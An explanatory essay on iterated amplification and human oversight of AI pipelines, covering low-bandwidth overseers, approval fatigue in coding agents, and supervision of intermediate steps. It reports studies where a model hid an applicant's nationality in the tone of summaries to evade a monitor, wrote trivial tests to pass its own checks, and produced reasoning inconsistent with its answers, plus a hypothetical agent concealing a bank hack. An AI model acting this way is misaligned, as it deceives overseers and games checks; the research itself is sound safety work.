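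The difference may not matter much for a fixed list, since engineers could test every item on it, but it matters a great deal for a limit on length. Ten words of typical English carry about 27 bits because each word makes the next one easier to guess. An attacker, however, could choose any ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which would carry 133 bits, well past the level that Christiano considered unsafe. A ten-word limit would therefore also need a rule against unusual wording. Christiano described the resulting node as one that can answer only the billion most common questions, which limits both the number of questions and how strange they can be.

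The table also gives about 2.6 bits per word for typical English. At this rate, a language model with a context of 100,000 words can take in 260,000 bits, or 2,600 times the upper figure. A subagent that reads a single web page of 1,000 words takes in 26 times the upper figure. So a context window limits how much a model can take in at once, but the limit is too loose to keep dangerous inputs out, which is what mattered for Christiano's argument.

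Many human nodes would fail the same test. A worker with 15 minutes can read perhaps 3,000 words, or nearly 8,000 bits, so she would have to work very unusually to stay under 100 bits. Christiano allows an attack to consist of several messages, so everything a node reads during a task should count towards the limit. At the same rate, 100 bits is about 38 words. If a node asks 16 sub-questions, each reply can be about two words long, and the node would have to handle nearly everything else through pointers without reading it.

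Saunders thought Christiano's optimism was about the low-bandwidth version, so he warned people who found the high-bandwidth version plausible against counting Christiano's confidence as further evidence for it. With high-bandwidth overseers, an input that corrupts one copy can spread to others, and a larger tree has more chances for this to start. In the ten-level tree of 1.1 billion workers from Christiano's relativity example, a one-in-a-million chance of corruption per worker would mean about 1,100 corrupted workers.

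Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach after working through the low-bandwidth version. He still thought experiments with the high-bandwidth version were useful, because if people who can read for 15 minutes can't split a task well, people who see ten words surely can't either.

### Skills that only work on the whole

Wei Dai's translation example shows why some tasks are hard to split this finely. A translator learns to translate new sentences by seeing many others alongside their translations. She may be unable to explain what she learned, and she can use it only by reading the whole sentence.

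Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) contains an extreme form of the same problem. Suppose a person's brain stores a function that assigns a random 0 or 1 to every string of zeros and ones. The only way to learn a string's value is to read her the string, one digit per second. If the group's procedure lasts N seconds, no copy of her can hear more than N digits. The group also can't infer a longer string's value from the values of shorter ones, because the function is random. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, since the new helpers have the same limit.

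Languages are not random functions, so a group could recover part of what the translator knows. In Christiano's sketch, one node considers every way of cutting the sentence in two and asks others for plausible meanings of each part. Other nodes judge which meanings fit together. Further down, nodes check whether a phrase is an idiom or look for similar phrases in a database. Christiano had tried proposing ways to split tasks that other people named as seemingly hard to split, and he found it very hard to get stuck.

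Wei Dai replied that this method relies on the linguistics the nodes can state explicitly. If they all lack the concept of implicature (what a speaker suggests without saying it), consulting more copies won't supply it. He also asked how the group would learn from a customer who sends back a bad translation, when the mistake could be anywhere in an enormous tree. Saunders suggested tracing the mistake back node by node. Christiano preferred to add the correction to a store of experience that the group would consult next time. That might work for a mistranslated phrase, but it is less clear that it would lead the group to a missing concept.

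Christiano used the term "impoverished overseer" for a node that has lost abilities in this way, like the one that can only suggest a dictionary. Outside information could make up for the loss unless such nodes had also lost the general ability to reason. He called nodes universal if large enough groups of them can become arbitrarily capable, and he left open whether impoverished overseers are universal.

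*Capability amplification* includes a demanding test of this. People who have never encountered calculus must together write a very good textbook on general relativity, with only one day each. A day may not be enough for any of them to understand the theory. The group would have to spread the understanding over many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano commented that this sounds like a hard problem.

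Christiano later suggested that people might share a theory in this way by describing it as "the only object that satisfies both A and B", with one node responsible for A and another for B. He argued that anything people can formalise can be spread among nodes like this, because intuition mainly helps them reach faster what they could also reach by formal steps. A critic doubted that scientific work can be divided so neatly, and imagined a scientist who spends a week absorbing everything done so far, runs out of time, and is replaced by another who has to do the same. Christiano asked for an example of knowledge that can't be spread among short-lived workers. Neither could settle the matter by argument, but the textbook would be a fair test.

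### Losing the judgement along with the skill

Wei Dai also argued that splitting could damage the cooperation it was meant to protect. A person who tries to be helpful forms a picture of the user, works out what a request probably means, and weighs the user's wishes against keeping the user in control. She may be unable to explain how she does this, just as a translator may be unable to explain French. Nodes that see only fragments may read requests too literally and miss ambiguities. They could try to learn better judgement from people outside the group, but they would face the original dilemma again, because long exchanges could corrupt the people or the nodes and short ones would leave out too much.

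Christiano answered that cooperation requires less than this. If a user asks an AI system to make some money and it hacks a bank, unaware that the user would object, Christiano counts this as incompetence. The system would be uncooperative if it hid the hacking because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He hoped nodes would avoid such deliberate wrongdoing from the start and become better at understanding people as the group grows.

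Wei Dai accepted that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. This answers the claim that nodes that see little can't be cooperative at all. But cooperating would still take some judgement, because a node has to recognise that it is only guessing what the user wants and should check. Nobody in the exchange could show whether a node that reads ten words at a time would still have that much judgement.

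### Arguing over one pixel

Christiano's most concrete evidence that fine splitting can work came from a game about pictures, inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving's work on debate. Two players see a picture and argue about it in front of a judge who can't see it. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disagrees, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at an angle of 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily. A group of nodes could classify the picture by going through the same claims in reverse, from pixels to ears to cat.

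In 2018, OpenAI tried an automated version with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from six of its pixels, which is also the lower limit in Saunders's table. Two AI debaters, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, took turns revealing pixels to it. The judge identified many more digits correctly this way than from six pixels picked at random. But the debaters saw the whole picture when they chose what to show, and no node in a low-bandwidth tree may do that. The result therefore supports the claim that a judge needs to see very little, but not that a group can find the right pixels when all its members see as little as the judge.

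People who played the cat-and-dog version ran into other difficulties. One player won a round by pointing out that the animal had a tortoiseshell coat, which dogs can't have, but worried that an equally confident invented fact would have fooled a judge who knew less about animals. Whiskers were nearly impossible to establish with one pixel. Players could also agree that a pixel was dark but disagree about whether it was part of a nose or black fur on the chest. Revealing another pixel doesn't directly settle such a dispute, because it is about what the evidence means. Still, the player who won with the tortoiseshell argument came away more optimistic about debate.

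A reader of Christiano's argument raised a case that is closer to translation. Suppose the pictures show two people who look alike. Their friends can tell them apart at a glance but can't say how, so the friends have no simpler claim to make. The game works with cats and dogs partly because people already know how to describe the difference.

### A person replaced by a table

If a node can receive only a finite set of inputs, a lookup table can replace the person in it. Saunders pointed out that someone could give a person every possible input in advance and record her answers in a table. If her answers vary, they can ask several times and have the table choose among her answers at random. A group of such tables can do whatever the group of people could. So if a vast arrangement of lookup tables couldn't write the relativity textbook, low-bandwidth overseers couldn't either.

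At 200,000 inputs a year, one person would need 500 years to fill in a table of 10⁸ inputs, so 500 people could do it in one year. No group of people could fill in a table of 10³⁰ inputs in practice.

The smaller table would help with safety because people could prepare the answers in advance. A node may have only minutes while the system runs, but Saunders noted that preparation has no time limit. Researchers could train the overseers for years, write them a manual on how to split tasks without misleading anyone, and spend a long time looking for questions that the overseers get wrong.

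Wei Dai asked why people would still be needed if each one follows a manual to process fragments she can't put into context. Each person would work like a "human transistor", so researchers might as well write the algorithm themselves. Christiano replied that the algorithm might be far too slow to run directly, and that amplification with distillation could turn it into something fast. He also argued that even a person who answers only short questions can express much more than hand-written code. Saunders added that instructing people in ordinary language is easier than writing a formal program, though the result is harder to verify.

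Saunders thought the low-bandwidth version no longer fitted the usual description of the scheme as an AI system that learns to reason from humans. Humans would first have to work out how to reason explicitly in very small steps, and the system would learn from those steps. Much of the common sense that made human nodes attractive would be missing. Christiano wasn't sure how much of the reasoning people would have to work out for themselves. Assuming that amplification worked well, he thought it was about equally likely to rely on an explicit core of reasoning that researchers understood or on a messy one learned from people.

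## What did a human at every node contribute, and who does that work now?

Even if a lookup table ends up answering the questions, a person has to fill it in. Christiano and colleagues explain why with the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person at the top of the tree asks which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. Nodes further down split these questions again, for instance into construction costs, maintenance costs and disruption to the city. Someone then has to decide how much extra it is worth paying to serve more people, and which risks are acceptable. Nobody can look up the right answer, and real data on how a design turned out would arrive ten years late. The goal is defined only by how people split the questions and combine the answers.

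Researchers relied on the human for good intentions, common sense about what the question means, and a way of splitting the question that other people can follow and check. She wants the city to get the better system, so nobody has to turn that wish into a formula that a model could exploit. She knows without instructions that a cheap design is a bad one if it cuts off the hospital. Christiano and colleagues say that if there were an outside measure of quality, nobody would need a person to propose the split, and an AI could search for whatever predictor worked best.

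### A person who is mostly absent

HCH's definition places at each node a machine that perfectly imitates a person, Hugh, rather than Hugh himself. A comment under Christiano's post describes how one would build HCH from a prediction algorithm. The algorithm first learns to predict what Hugh says on his own, and each later version learns from the one before. Each version requires a training run, and HCH is the limit of infinitely many versions, so a real system can only approximate it.

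In iterated amplification, a person answers only a sample of the questions. Christiano and colleagues record which sub-questions the person asks and how the person combines the replies. They train a second model, the human predictor, to imitate these decisions and then produce the training data in the person's place. They expected this to take much less data than learning a whole task, because the predictor only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. But it needs new records throughout training, because the model that answers the sub-questions keeps changing and the predictor has to learn how a person would respond to the new answers. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) also allows, in a footnote, that the step in which a human answers with a model's help doesn't always need an actual human.

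In a trained system, "a human at every node" means that each node's behaviour comes from a sample of human decisions, through one or two layers of imitation. The trained model isn't a copy of the person. After Christiano corrected one reader of his work on this point, the reader concluded that the first trained model would be better than a person at some things and worse at others.

### An experiment without people, and one with them

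The 2018 experiment used no people. In one of its five toy problems, the model receives a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and must predict where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. A hand-written program plays the human. To find an item's position after ten shuffles, the program requests its position after five, then requests where five more would move it from there. Questions about a single shuffle get the correct answer immediately. The human predictor learned this way of splitting questions from about 7,000 queries to the program, and the main model learned to give the final answer in one step.

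The experiment showed that training can work when the goal is defined only by how problems are split into smaller ones. But the problems required no common sense or value judgements, so the experiment could not test what a human contributes.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that used human feedback to summarise books. Christiano was one of the project's two managers at OpenAI. A fixed algorithm cut each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each passage, using earlier summaries as context. The system then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This was repeated until one summary of the whole book remained.

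During training, people worked at some of the nodes. A paid labeler received the input to one node and either wrote a summary or chose the better of two that the model had written. Above the bottom level, the input consisted of the model's own summaries. Wu and colleagues judged it too expensive to have people do the rest of the tree. After training, the model wrote the summaries at every node without human help.

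Their timings show how long the work would have taken with a human at every node. A labeler needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 4 minutes to summarise it, so 200 passages would take almost 22 hours. One person could read and summarise the whole book in about 13. Splitting the book saved human time only because the model did most of the summarising and people checked a sample. In the time spent on roughly 100,000 labels, labelers could have read and summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

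The sample could also be very lopsided. In one version, the final stage of training used only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the one summary directly above them. The resulting model did about as well on whole books as one trained on all parts of the tree.

To test the system, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. On a seven-point scale, just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and over 15 percent scored a 5. On average, though, they were much worse than the human summaries, and many read like lists of events.

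One mistake shows how little a person at a node can contribute without context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A labeler higher up would have had no reason to correct this, because labelers judged each summary against the node's input, not against the book, and a summary that repeated the error would have matched its input.

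### Was the human a safe foundation?

Wei Dai argued that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in people, so researchers shouldn't assume that the human is safe and then try to prove, step by step, that each more powerful system built on humans is safe too. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he points out that Christiano's approach depends on people having a notion of how to help a user while keeping the user in control. A model that learns this notion from people also learns any gaps in it. A forged document that would fool a person would also fool a good imitation of that person.

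The motives of the person at each node also matter. Christiano usually pictured the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to google.com. He expected the resulting system to be imperfectly corrigible because Google engineers have imperfect motives, much as with other technologies. So even in his account, the good intentions at each node come from the overseer rather than the user.

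*Paul's research agenda FAQ* accepts part of the criticism. Zhu considers an assistant that accidentally talks its user into becoming a suicide bomber, although the user would approve of every step in the assistant's thinking. He calls this problem potentially severe but not fatal. A very capable human assistant could do the same, and Christiano's agenda doesn't aim to prevent it. Zhu adds that the more rational people are, the fewer conclusions anyone can lead them to this way. A human assistant with a bad idea misleads only a few people, so the comparison is fair for one user but less reassuring when millions consult the same model.

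Cohen, a researcher at Oxford, defends imitation more directly. He argues that no human has ever taken over the world and killed everyone, so a model that did this would be imitating humans extremely badly, and an advanced imitator would probably not make such a basic mistake. This is a good argument about a model that imitates people as they are, but amplification imitates a person with a large team of AI helpers, and nobody has a record of how such a person behaves. Yudkowsky also doubts that training produces a faithful imitation. He expects the model to match people on ordinary inputs but go wrong on special ones that look ordinary to it.

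A flawed human may still be better than an unfamiliar kind of mind. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the less human-like an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a new case. People know from long experience how other people go wrong, and can plan for some of it.

### Copying people and pleasing them

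All of this assumes the node copies a person. Christiano's 2016 post also described a version in which a model produces the output that a human would rate most highly with that same model's help. His intuition was that this version could probably be as capable as the learning algorithm behind it, while the imitating version probably could not.

The two can behave very differently even when they learn from the same people. Suppose a person gives a persuasive but false answer once in 1,000 times, and judges rate such answers above all others. A good imitator also gives one about once in 1,000 times. Now suppose a developer draws 1,000 answers from the imitator and keeps the one with the highest rating. The chance that at least one of them is persuasive and false, and therefore wins, is

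1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A model trained to imitate people makes their mistakes about as often as they do. A model trained to get the highest possible rating would give only the answers that rate highest, so a mistake that people rarely make can become its usual answer if raters score it highly.

Wu and colleagues used both methods. Their model first imitated labelers' summaries, then learned by trial and error to produce summaries that labelers would prefer, with a penalty for drifting too far from what it had learned by imitation. Reward worked better than imitation. On single passages, a smaller model that learned from 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one that learned from 20,000 written summaries, and people made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries. But the rewarded model picked up odd habits, and at one point strongly favoured summaries that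 began by saying that some character "reflects".

Christiano's agenda always relied on more than imitation. According to Zhu, the model learns to take actions that people would rate highly, say from 1 to 5, if they had just seen it act. Zhu argues that this is much easier than learning human values, because a model with even a crude understanding of people can predict that they would object to being killed or manipulated. That is plausible for actions people can recognise as harmful, but when they can't, the rating rewards whatever looks good, so the agenda also needs its audits.

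### What fills a node today

Each node in a current pipeline is a language model that first learned to predict text, most of it written by people, and then went through further training, including reinforcement learning (training by reward). *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that the first stage teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. If this is right, something human-like remains in the node, but it is a character put together from many people's writing, not a person chosen for good judgement, as Hugh could be in HCH.

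Of the human's contributions, the model replaces common sense most convincingly, because it learned from so much human writing. Its intentions are less certain. Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether later training gives models goals beyond those of the character they play. It also raises the possibility that longer and more intensive training will make future models less like human characters. Cohen's argument for imitation would then give less assurance of safety, because reward would shape more of the model's behaviour.

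### What people still check

Some human judgement remains at the top, where a user approves plans, actions or results. The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at first asked users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users switched off all approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening, but acknowledges that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks.

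Among the agents that customers build on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97 percent of the agent's requests to take single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97 percent figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of those actions were probably harmless.

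A controlled test gives better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and in each session it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected the command. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic's head-to-head figures imply this breakdown:

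| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A human reviewer would be most useful for the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed, but the testers caught only 5 percent of those, compared with 15 percent of the ones it blocked. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Testers also grew less careful during a session, rejecting about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

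The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product. Even with these caveats, the gap is so wide that routine approval doesn't look like a strong safeguard. Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team plans in August and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its apps.

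So a model now reviews each step, but it looks for fewer problems than a human node would. The check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It isn't designed to catch a subagent that does the wrong task harmlessly.

### Ten thousand agents in 88 hours

Even attentive people could review only a small part of what the largest pipelines produce. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the solution came 88 hours after the first agents started, from a group in which about 10,000 agents worked at once. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output.

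At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 97.5 billion words. Reading them at 200 words a minute would take 8.1 million hours, or about 4,000 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. To keep up with the agents, 92,000 people, about nine per agent, would have had to read for 88 hours without a break. A human node in HCH also has to work out the answers, not just read.

Reading only the messages would be more manageable. At 30 seconds each, they would take 22,500 hours, or 256 people reading for 88 hours without sleep. But the agents produced about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so the messages may leave out most of the work. Reading a random 1 percent of the messages would take 225 hours, which six people could do in a week. People therefore can't serve as the nodes in a run of this size, but they can still audit it, as Christiano's training scheme requires.

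OpenAI's staff worked at the top, choosing the problems and giving different versions of the question to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That check lets people accept the proof without trusting the agents' intentions or reading what they wrote along the way.

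### What approval at the top leaves to the models

Most tasks have no such check, so more depends on the person who approves the plan or the result. People seem to take plans seriously. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, 13 times the rate for single actions, though this doesn't prove that they reject the right ones. Reviewing a plan is also a user's best chance to supply good intentions, by making sure the agent has understood what they want.

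Users also add some common sense. About a third of their interruptions supply missing technical context or a correction, and on complex tasks the agent stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask in this way. But in a large pipeline, a subagent's question reaches the user only if the subagent recognises that it is uncertain and every call above it passes the question on. The agents that triple-counted YouTube views in Zhu's example had no doubts to report. Someone who approved the plan "increase views" and later saw a higher number would have had no reason to doubt the result either.

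The person at the top also has a different job from Christiano's overseer, whom he imagined as a careful, well-briefed person who judged the system's behaviour. The person at the top is now a user who wants to get work done, and who often turns to an agent because the work is too long or too difficult to do alone. The people who rate a model's answers during training are closer to Christiano's overseer, but they finish rating before the user's task begins.

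For the transit system, a pipeline could make all the comparisons and give the city a recommendation with a summary of the reasons. Officials could reject it, ask for another or change the goal. But models would already have decided which neighbourhoods to study and how to weigh a late-night bus against a year of roadworks. Officials would review those choices only if they appeared in the summary.

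## What did readable intermediate steps guarantee?

Suppose the officials in the transit example receive every message the models exchanged, not just a summary. Those messages show how the pipeline reached its recommendation only under two conditions, which the rule about readable steps did not distinguish. First, the messages must carry all the information that passes between nodes, or the record is incomplete. Second, training must not have shaped the messages to improve the final result. If it has, a model may have learned wording that has a useful effect on the next node regardless of what the words mean to a person.

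HCH satisfies both conditions. In the weak version, copies of Hugh exchange only questions and answers, and each copy tries to help the one who asked. Nobody adjusts Hugh's phrasing to raise the top-level answer's score. Iterated amplification stays close to this, since the model learns to imitate the team's answer to one question at a time. A pipeline can satisfy the first condition but fail the second, and its log will still look normal.

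### A loan application in two steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step pipeline built from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. First, the model reads a loan application and rewrites it without the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the application based only on the rewritten text. Another copy of the model, which stays fixed during training, monitors the rewrite and penalizes any mention of nationality, even an implicit one. The second step therefore gets all its information about the applicant from text that the monitor has read.

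The researchers invented the applications so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70 percent of the time. A model could get every decision right by using nationality, but could expect to get only about 70 percent right without it.

The model was then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives the rewriting step credit for the decision that follows. The trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

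In one of their examples, a 38-year-old teacher earns $61,468 a year, spends $61,113 and wants to borrow $5,000. When the application described her as Welsh, which made "accept" the correct decision, the model wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When it described her as English, which made "reject" correct, the model gave the same figures but wrote that her margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. Neither text mentions her nationality. A careful reader of the Welsh version might object that $355 left over at the end of the year is no reason for confidence, but would take this for an ordinary lapse of judgement and have no reason to suspect that the tone conveyed the applicant's nationality to the next step.

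Farquhar and colleagues showed that the model's decisions depended on nationality. When they changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct decision, the model's score fell sharply.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers suspect that it already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. So the monitor had not caused the model to hide the information. The reward for correct decisions was enough to make the model convey nationality, and it did so in the way that came most naturally to it.

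### Ought's argument for judging the process

In 2022, Ought had argued that AI developers should avoid this kind of training where they can. It placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In process-based systems, people understand how the task splits into parts and supervise each step of the reasoning directly. In outcome-based systems, developers adjust all the parts together to improve the final result.

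Ought's example of a process is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. You clarify what kind of iron and what benefit you mean, search for papers, and check whether each study addresses the question, is a randomised trial and has an acceptable risk of bias. Then you summarise the studies that pass. If the answer is right, that is because each step was sound. Engineers had the same kind of reason to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had launched one like it before.

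For contrast, Ought describes MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its three neural networks resembles a model of the game, since it takes a position and a move and produces the next position. But training tunes all three networks jointly to choose winning moves, so the "positions" that pass between them need not correspond to anything on a board.

This is why Ought expected parts to be easier to verify if developers had not optimised them together. When a part has been trained only for its own task, someone can inspect it without knowing what the rest of the system does with its output. Training the whole system for one score "messes with the meaning of the components", in Ought's words, and soon nobody can interpret them separately. In the loan pipeline, anyone who judged the first step as a summariser would still have found it adequate, but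 it had also acquired a second function that made sense only in combination with the next step.

Ought also preferred process because, for many of the questions it cared about, such as the long-term effects of a policy, results arrive too late to train on. A system that is never trained on an outcome measure also doesn't learn to game one.

Ought largely conceded that such systems would perform worse. Developers can nearly always improve a given score by training everything together, and in both computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had replaced more structured ones. Ought hoped that in advanced process-based systems, one part might reject another part's proposed change if it improved results but made the system less clear. A reader of Ought's post asked why the people maintaining the system would ever install such a rule, when they would be under strong pressure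 to do the opposite. The same reader thought that economics might do more to preserve modular systems. A company building a robotic arm can train one network to go from camera images to motor commands, but it is cheaper to combine general vision and action networks that many other companies also use.

That prediction partly fits today's pipelines. A company that writes instructions for somebody else's general-purpose model doesn't train the orchestrator and the subagents together on its own task. But the model's developer may have trained it to work with copies of itself on other tasks, and any habits of wording it picked up there would carry over to the company's pipeline.

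Another critic objected that overseers who supervise each step can only hope that nothing else is going on between the steps. For example, an AI system might think for five hours and then propose to send an email. At least on some versions of the idea, an overseer who approves the email has supervised that step, even without knowing anything about the five hours of thinking. If the system has formed its own aims in that time, a reasonable-looking email may serve them.

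Ought's answer was to limit how much each part computes and how much unreadable information it retains. The time limit on workers in HCH served the same purpose. The critic accepted that tight limits would remove the danger but doubted that a system under them could do much useful work. This is a disagreement about premise 2 of the safety case, that hard tasks break down into small ones, so arguments about readability cannot settle it.

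### Scoring steps and scoring answers

A year later, the objection about performance looked weaker. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two models that scored solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. One was trained on feedback on each step, the other on feedback on final results. A third model wrote many solutions to each problem, and each scorer selected the one it rated highest. The scorer trained on steps selected a correct solution more often, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax" because the method that seemed safer also worked better, but said it was unknown how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

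The comparison tested choosing among finished solutions, not training a model against step scores for a long time. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a weakness in that kind of training. The step scorer is itself a trained model, so it can be biased or badly calibrated, and the model being trained can learn to exploit it. A program that checks only whether the final answer is correct is much harder to fool, but it doesn't show which steps helped.

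Much of the recent progress in reasoning models came from training that rewards correct final answers. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, measured how such training affects the reasoning. They used chess because a strong engine can check nearly every claim. Their models first studied 10,000 written analyses in a fixed format, each of which considered three candidate moves, gave the chance of winning after each, and chose one. The researchers then rewarded some copies only for good moves, and others for both good moves and each claim in the analysis that the engine confirmed. A smaller model went through the same stages on school mathematics problems.

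| Model and task | Training | Correct answers | Answers that agree with the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chess | Written examples only | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| | Plus reward for the answer | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| | Plus reward for answer and claims | 53.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chess | Written examples only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| | Plus reward for the answer | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| | Plus reward for answer and claims | 54.5% | 98.5% |
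| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | Written examples only | 44.6% | 82.1% |
| | Plus reward for the answer | 76.0% | 62.1% |
| | Plus reward for answer and claims | 76.3% | 88.9% |

When trained with a reward only for its answer, the second model more than doubled its share of correct moves. But in nearly 70 percent of positions, it didn't choose the move it had rated highest in its own analysis. Its stated chances of winning were off by 73 percentage points on average, up from 35 before this training. Writing "50 percent" every time would have produced a smaller error, because that estimate can never be more than 50 points off.

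This failure differs from the one in the loan pipeline, where the text carried more information than its words conveyed because the second step depended on it. The chess model wrote its analysis and chose its move in one continuous output, and it evidently didn't need an accurate analysis to choose the right move. Since nothing rewarded accuracy, the analysis got worse. The first model also began to repeat itself, and the average number of different moves it considered fell from 2.20 to 1.65.

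Rewarding the claims repaired the text without reducing accuracy, which supports OpenAI's earlier finding in a setting where models actually train on the scores. Kim and colleagues also avoided the weakness that *VeriGate* describes, because their checks use fixed rules, arithmetic and a chess engine. But such checks can't confirm how much a late-night bus is worth to a neighbourhood. Agreement between answer and reasoning also doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answer, since a model that picked its move first and then wrote an analysis to match would score perfectly. The method does ensure that most of the individual claims are true, which may matter more to someone using an analysis than how the model arrived at its move.

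### Rewarding a step before anyone knows the result

Farquhar and colleagues took another route. Instead of checking the content of each step, they removed the reward that made the loan model's wording drift. Their method is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action counts as good if it leads to a high total:

reward now + expected reward from all later steps.

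Under MONA, the total for the same action is

reward now + approval now,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer in advance.

In the loan pipeline, the rewriting step is therefore rewarded only by the monitor. A slanted summary may still help the second step reach the profitable decision, but the first step isn't rewarded for that, so training creates no incentive to slant the summary. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and its decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed the nationality in the applications. Both models had the same monitor and the same rewards at each step, and differed only in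 whether later rewards flowed back to earlier steps.

In a second experiment, which resembles a common arrangement in coding pipelines, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid, correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Someone who read these tests one at a time would have found each of them correct. The model's measured score was high, but its score on a separate set of good tests was low. With MONA, the measured score was lower, but the programs were better.

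The most important result for pipelines may come from a failed variant in which approval depended on outcomes. The researchers gave each rewritten application to a frozen decision-maker, a model that no longer learned, and rewarded the rewriting model according to how the decision turned out. The rewriting model soon began to express nationality through the tone of its summaries again. The frozen model reacted to gloomy summaries as most readers would, without ever having learned a code, and the rewriting model learned to exploit this.

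So a developer who trains an orchestrator on final results while keeping its subagents fixed has not preserved the second condition. Training them together can make matters worse. In the original experiment, one model learned both steps. It first found a trick that required little coordination, and later a better one that required the two steps to adapt to each other. Replacing the reader with one that had not trained with the writer might expose such a private convention, because the message would lose some of its effect, but it would not expose a slant that works on every reader.

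MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns stored answers. It also doesn't stop a model from acting on undesirable aims that come from a source other than the training incentive it removes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to control later steps and rewards, but that the model still has an incentive to make its steps look better to the overseer than they are. MONA therefore protects messages from pressure to produce a good final result but exposes them to pressure to win the overseer's approval, which copies of Hugh never faced when writing to each other.

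MONA also lowers performance, almost by definition. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer asked to approve the move in advance would probably have refused. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the models of early 2025, because the dangers from AI systems were still limited. They wanted it to be ready for systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate.

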